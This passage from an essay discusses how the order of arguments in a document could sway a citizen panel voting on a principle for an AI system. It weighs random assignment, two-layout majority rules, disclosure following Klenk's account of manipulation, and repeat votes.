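To take reasonable care before a vote, developers could start by testing whether the layout changes how human readers answer a question about the principle itself. If it does, the developers have to address the gap. The simplest way is to show each of the two layouts to a random half of the panel, which gives an expected majority of 52.5 votes.

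Random assignment prevents the developers from favouring one side by choosing between the two layouts, but it doesn't make any reader less sensitive to order. If only the fifteen are sensitive, random assignment is much like tossing a coin for each of them, and the principle would still fail about 13 times in 100. In those cases, the same people with the same opinions would have rejected it because of who received which document.

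The vote depends more on chance if more members are sensitive. In the most extreme case that fits the totals, with 95 sensitive members, the expected result is still 52.5, but the principle would pass only about two times in three.

A stricter rule would require a majority under each layout. The principle would fail this rule because it wins 60 per cent under A but only 45 per cent under B. Given the same responses, it would probably pass if readers were randomly assigned to layouts and a simple majority overall were enough.

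Neither rule is neutral. Suppose everyone who rejects the principle accepts the opposite one, that public bodies should give less weight to people living a century from now. The opposite principle would get 40 per cent support under A and 55 per cent under B, so it would also fail the two-layout rule. That rule therefore favours whatever policy is already in place. This seems right for a principle that would be hard to repeal, such as a value that developers intend to build into an AI system for decades. It is less attractive when delay is harmful or when the existing policy never had to pass such a test.

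The rule also needs more people. If each layout goes to only 50 randomly chosen citizens, a principle that 55 per cent of the population would accept under either layout would fail about half the time by chance, because it has to win in both groups. With 500 citizens for each layout, it would pass about 97 times in 100. Someone also has to limit the number of layouts, because each additional one can only make a principle harder to pass, and an opponent could defeat almost anything by adding one that is confusing enough.

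### Other precautions

The developers could have independent teams arrange the arguments, but those teams might still favour the same side if they use similar AI systems or share the same idea of a clear essay. It may be better to ask a supporter and an opponent of the principle each for the layout that most favours their side while still being honest in their view. If the principle wins a majority under the opponent's layout, the developers have good evidence that the result doesn't depend on their own choice of layout. The argument for this precaution, like the argument for random order, is based on what it would rule out, not on trials of ratification procedures.

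Disclosure is the most obvious precaution, and the developers in the known version owed the panel at least that. But Klenk argues that transparency alone does not prevent manipulation, because manipulation depends on why the influencer chose a particular means. A company explaining its algorithm might make a video because videos help people understand the algorithm, or because videos make people like the company. In the second case, Klenk considers the explanation itself manipulative. The developers could similarly mention the gap in a footnote on the last page so that nobody could accuse them of hiding it.

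Even sincere disclosure may have little effect. Klenk cites a finding that telling people an advertisement is personalised does not significantly change their decisions. He infers that organisations must consider how the audience will understand the information. For the panel, this could mean stating both percentages before the vote and giving each member a copy of the other layout. No experiment has shown that this would shrink the gap for this document, so the developers should include it in their tests.

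Disclosure can also help people outside the panel. A journalist or an opponent who knows the figures can demand a vote under both layouts, even if the figures don't change how any member reads. Klenk suggests that regulators could assess an organisation's motives by asking which means of influence were available and which one it chose. The developers could make this possible by keeping every layout they considered, along with its clarity ratings and test votes. A regulator could then see if they had tried 20 layouts and always kept the more persuasive one.

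Letting members choose their own order would give them more control. However, the menu has to list one side first, and many people may start there. Others may start with the side they already favour, which would strengthen the opinions they came with. The developers would no longer choose the order for everyone, but the votes could depend on it as much as before.

A second vote some weeks later would reveal effects that fade. If the principle won 60 votes on the day and 48 a month later, the organisation would have good reason not to treat it as ratified. A stable result would be weaker evidence, because members may remember how they voted and want to be consistent, or may now see the issue as layout A presented it. The second vote would be more informative if each member first read the layout she had not seen and discussed the issue with people who had seen that layout first.

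Few organisations could afford all of this for every decision, and most decisions don't need it. It generally makes sense to start with the steps that are nearly free, which are adding a question about the vote to an existing clarity test and printing two layouts. A larger panel and a second vote cost much more, and are worth the money mainly when the test shows that the layout could change the outcome or when the principle would be hard to reverse.
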